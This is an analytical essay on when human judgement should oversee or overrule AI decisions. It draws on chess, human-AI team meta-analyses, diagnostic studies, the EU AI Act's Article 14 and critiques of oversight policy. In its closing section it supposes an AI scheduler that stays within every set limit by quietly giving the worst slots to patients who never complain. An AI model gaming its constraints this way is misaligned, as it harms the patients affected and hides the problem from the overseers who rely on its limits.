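In 1960, Licklider thought the partnership between people and computers was "probably not the ultimate paradigm", and he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider therefore allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history.

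The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, takes this to mean that augmentation may be a passing stage on the way to full automation, but one long enough to be worth thinking about. He notes that programs that must have looked like rapid progress in 1960 turned out to be less than they seemed, so Licklider's dates deserve less weight than his general point.

Licklider also described some automated systems that he did not consider symbiosis. The people who remained in them were there "more to help than to be helped", and mainly did what engineers had failed to automate. A manager who approves the work of an AI with better judgement than hers has a similar role, though her approval may not help.

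### What happened in chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov, with each player allowed to consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov said the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

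In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine by using a better process. Writers on technology have since repeated this story as proof that people and AI do best together.

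The advantage did not last. Chess programs kept improving until a player who overrode one usually made a worse move. Nearly all top-level correspondence games now end in draws, even though players have days for each move and the rules allow them to use programs, conditions that should give people their best chance to contribute. Players still choose openings and decide which lines to analyse, but they can rarely turn that into a win.

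Draws are imperfect evidence that the human adds nothing, since chess may be a draw when both sides play well. Chess also favours the machine about as much as a task can, because the rules are complete, both sides can see every piece, and nobody disputes that the aim is checkmate. The clinic manager's problems seldom have these features.

### Experiments with people, AI and both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores. A g of 0.5 means the averages are about half a standard deviation apart.

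| People with AI, compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| People alone, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than both did together. The gain in creation tasks, such as writing or making images, could be due to chance.

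The last two rows matter most here, and two tasks from a single study illustrate them. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people using the AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people using the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, human judgement adds most on tasks that people already do well without the AI.

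These results are partly out of date. Most of the AI systems were not generative, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. More than 95 per cent of the systems left the final decision to the person, so the experiments hardly tested other arrangements. Only three experiments divided a task between the person and the AI in advance.

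The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, with an almost entirely new set of studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover 420 papers and find much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

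AI agents found and read the papers for this update and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company rechecked random samples. Its decisions matched 90 per cent of those from the first screening and 83 per cent of those made after a full reading. The researchers describe their own checking as a sanity check, so the update's figures may well contain some errors, but the agreement with the earlier result is reassuring.

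*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider reading of the literature. Where AI is already better than people at decisions that can be scored, adding a person has repeatedly made the results worse, unless the collaboration was deliberately designed.

### Diagnosis

Medicine is a harder test than chess because doctors have to decide what to find out. In October 2026 Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for a system called MAI-DxO, which asks for information about a case, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main figures:

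| | MAI-DxO | Doctors with references | Doctors without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex published cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and doctors 47.

A gap this large probably reflects a real difference in ability at this task, but the task was a simulation. The doctors worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally send such difficult cases to specialists or a team. Nobody had to examine a frightened patient, notice that she was short of breath, or work out that she had misunderstood a question. EconoTimes also notes that the simulations did not measure treatment or patients' health. The study did not test doctors who were using the system, so it does not show whether a doctor should be able to overrule the system.

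Tests on real patient records reduce some of these doubts. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI outperforms human physicians on emergency diagnoses*, OpenAI's o1 model found the exact diagnosis or a very close one more often than two doctors did in 76 emergency cases from a Boston hospital. The researchers called for trials with current patients and did not conclude that AI should replace doctors.

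A few experiments have compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Those who had it scored 76 per cent and those who did not scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written careful instructions for the model, while the doctors had no training in using it, so the way the doctors asked their questions may partly explain why those with GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone.

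In 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found something similar with radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI's predictions were more accurate than most of the radiologists', yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the trials with planted errors, doctors made the opposite mistake and followed wrong advice. Because doctors can evidently trust a machine too much in some cases and too little in others, a general warning to be more sceptical is a poor remedy.

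The largest comparison covered 46,912 real emergency visits in New York, though it concerned hospital admissions, not diagnoses. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, triage nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 85.4 per cent for a statistical model. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve its accuracy, apparently because the nurses knew little about who would be admitted that the model could not get from the records.

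A better result came from giving people and AI different jobs. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues used an AI program to sort X-rays by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. This method found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual practice of having two radiologists read every woman's X-rays, and it required 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so its results don't show how much the radiologists contributed.

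### Values and goals

An AI can only be accurate about a particular question, and a person has to choose that question. Suppose an AI correctly diagnoses an elderly man's tumour and correctly predicts that surgery would give him six more months, many of them in hospital. He may still refuse the surgery. Doctors accept such refusals, even though they know more medicine than the patient, because the patient has to live with the result.

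The example supports keeping human judgement as the final check in two of the three senses, the power to refuse and the choice of goals. It doesn't support the third, the ability to detect errors, because the AI made none. The power to refuse in the example also belongs to the patient rather than to whoever operates the system, so a clinic manager who overrules a good prediction about which patients will turn up cannot appeal to the patient's right to refuse.

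People sometimes find out what they want only by having to choose. An AI might also learn what the patient wants, and perhaps predict his choice better than he could himself, which might make it a very good adviser. But if it acted on its prediction without asking, the patient would have no chance to choose something else.

A technical system can also contain hidden value choices. Clinics that double-book often use software to choose the slots by predicting who will miss an appointment. Michele Samorani and colleagues found that this practice made Black patients wait about 30 per cent longer than others, because the software rated them as more likely not to turn up. The predictions could all be as accurate as possible and the schedule efficient by its own standard. A manager who checked each booking for errors would find nothing wrong, so she would have to look at who was waiting and ask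 whether she wanted a schedule like that.

### Knowledge the AI lacks

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that very reliably predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The clinic manager's receptionists had this kind of fact because they knew how they chose whom to call.

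The best reason for letting a less accurate judge overrule a more accurate one is that the less accurate judge may still be able to detect the other's errors. Any one surprise that could affect a case is rare, but Licklider observed that the combined probability of all the unlikely situations is often too large to neglect. If 200 surprises each have a one in 2,000 chance of affecting a case, about one case in ten will involve at least one of them.

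Meehl also knew that people think they have found a broken leg more often than they really have, which weakens the argument. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The experts were clearly better in only eight, although they often had more information than the formula. A manager who overrules the AI whenever a patient "sounded reliable on the phone" probably makes her predictions worse.

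She can tell a language model the fact and see whether its answer changes, which she could not do with Meehl's formula. If the answer changes, she has improved the prediction without replacing the AI's judgement with her own. If it doesn't, she at least has to explain to herself why the fact matters more than the AI's answer suggests. This works only if she can put the fact into words and realises that the AI doesn't have it.

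### Accountability

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that only people can be accountable for what they do with a language model's output, however capable the model becomes. Being accountable means belonging to a practice in which others can challenge a person, demand reasons and impose consequences. Fenoglio leaves open whether some future institution could give an AI a place in such a practice.

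A person can be accountable for an AI system without approving every output. The head of a hospital can be accountable for choosing a diagnostic system, for the evidence behind that choice and for what happens to patients, without reviewing any diagnoses. Accountability is still a good reason for someone to have the power to stop the system and to answer for its goals.

Having someone to hold responsible can be a bad reason for adding a reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A junior doctor who has thirty seconds to approve each of an AI's diagnoses fits this description. The doctor's review gives the hospital someone to blame without making patients safer.

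### Errors shared by many copies

Suppose 1,000 clinics face the same question. If each manager decides alone and has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, about 100 clinics will make the mistake, and hardly ever more than 150. If all of them follow one AI model that is wrong on about 5 per cent of such questions, the average falls to 50 mistakes per question, but all 1,000 clinics will be wrong together on about one question in twenty.

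The AI is still the better choice if harm grows in proportion to the number of mistakes, but it may be the worse one if harm grows faster than that. For example, neighbouring hospitals might absorb the patients of 100 badly run clinics but not those of 1,000. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that firms can make worse hiring decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even though each would gain by adopting it alone.

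Human judgement protects against the model's mistakes only if it is independent of the model. A thousand clinic managers who find the model's advice convincing will make the same mistake it does. But only some managers need to decide without the AI. If 20 of the 1,000 clinics worked without it, about 18 would avoid a mistake that the other 980 had made, and the difference in results could expose it. This is a reason to preserve some people's ability to detect errors, but a rather weak reason to give every manager the final say.

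### When the machine's decision is final

Few of these reasons apply to line calls in tennis. The computer scientist Gerhard Fischer notes in *A Research Framework Focused on AI and Humans* that electronic systems have replaced line judges at major tournaments and that neither the players nor the referee can challenge a call. The only question is where the ball landed, everyone agrees on the rule, and the umpire has no special knowledge to add.

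People still had to step in when the line-calling system failed at Wimbledon in July 2025. An operator had switched it off on part of Centre Court by mistake, so it made no call when a shot by Sonay Kartal landed out. The umpire stopped play and had the players replay the point. Kartal's opponent, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, complained that the umpire had seen the ball land out and should have said so. Her complaint was fair, because even a person who calls lines less accurately than a working machine can do much better than one that is switched off. The umpire mainly needed to notice that the system had stopped, which takes far less skill than judging a ball to the millimetre.

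### Oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that sort job applications or set priorities among emergency patients. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

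When a system identifies people from a distance, such as by matching faces in a crowd with a list of suspects, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. As with two AI critics, the second check adds little if both people make the same mistakes, and they are likely to when comparing the same two similar faces.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. That year the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

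The law is firmest on the overseer's power to refuse. It also requires developers to help overseers detect errors, but awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since doctors trained to evaluate AI critically still followed wrong advice. Article 14 does not require anyone to check whether the overseer's interventions improve the results.

Ben Green, an American researcher, had already criticised this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that most people cannot provide the oversight they require. Worse, he thinks the policies lead people to accept flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and when something goes wrong, that official gets the blame rather than the people who bought the algorithm.

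Green would require the agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. The human decisions that an algorithm replaces would often fail this demanding standard too, and if officials already decide badly, waiting for perfect evidence also harms people. But Green's main point still holds. If the case for a system depends on a person catching its errors, somebody should measure whether people do catch them.

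His criticism is strongest against oversight meant to catch errors. It is weaker against the power to refuse, since even an unskilled reviewer can halt the system when many people complain.

### Appeals, audits and limits

A person can keep authority over an AI without approving each decision. Three alternatives have different strengths:

| Arrangement | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | Can stop a mistake before it does harm | Needs a reviewer who can tell which decisions are wrong |
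| Appeal to a person | The people affected pick out the cases | Misses mistakes that nobody notices or contests |
| Audit of past decisions | The reviewer knows how things turned out | Comes too late for those already harmed |
| Limits set in advance | People settle the goals without time pressure | Nobody can foresee every case |

Appeals are useful when the AI lacks a fact, because the person appealing often knows it. If software marks a patient as unreliable, she can explain that she missed three appointments while she was in hospital. But an appeal may correct one case without changing the system. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a crude averaging formula to claim debts from people on benefits. From 2017 a tribunal rejected the method in individual cases, but the government kept using it until late 2019.

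People need less judgement to audit an AI's decisions than to approve them. The manager may be much worse than the AI at predicting which patients will turn up on Monday, but on Tuesday she can count the missed appointments as well as anyone. She can also compare waiting times between groups of patients and find differences that reviewing bookings one at a time would not reveal. Auditing loses this advantage when outcomes become known slowly or never. For example, a job applicant whom a company rejects never gets the chance to show how well she would have worked there.

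Limits suit the choice of goals best. The manager could let the AI arrange the bookings alone, provided it never drops a patient, never puts three people into one slot, and returns to the old schedule if average waiting times rise by a fifth. She doesn't need to outperform the AI at anything to set these rules, and a simple program can enforce them. The rules will sometimes block a sound proposal, for example if putting three patients in one slot would be right on a particular morning.

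They also cover only what she thought of. If the AI keeps average waiting times down by giving the least popular hours to patients who never complain, it will stay within every limit, and nobody will appeal. She would find out only if her audit included appointment times, and she might not think to include them until a receptionist mentioned that the same few people always came at seven in the morning.
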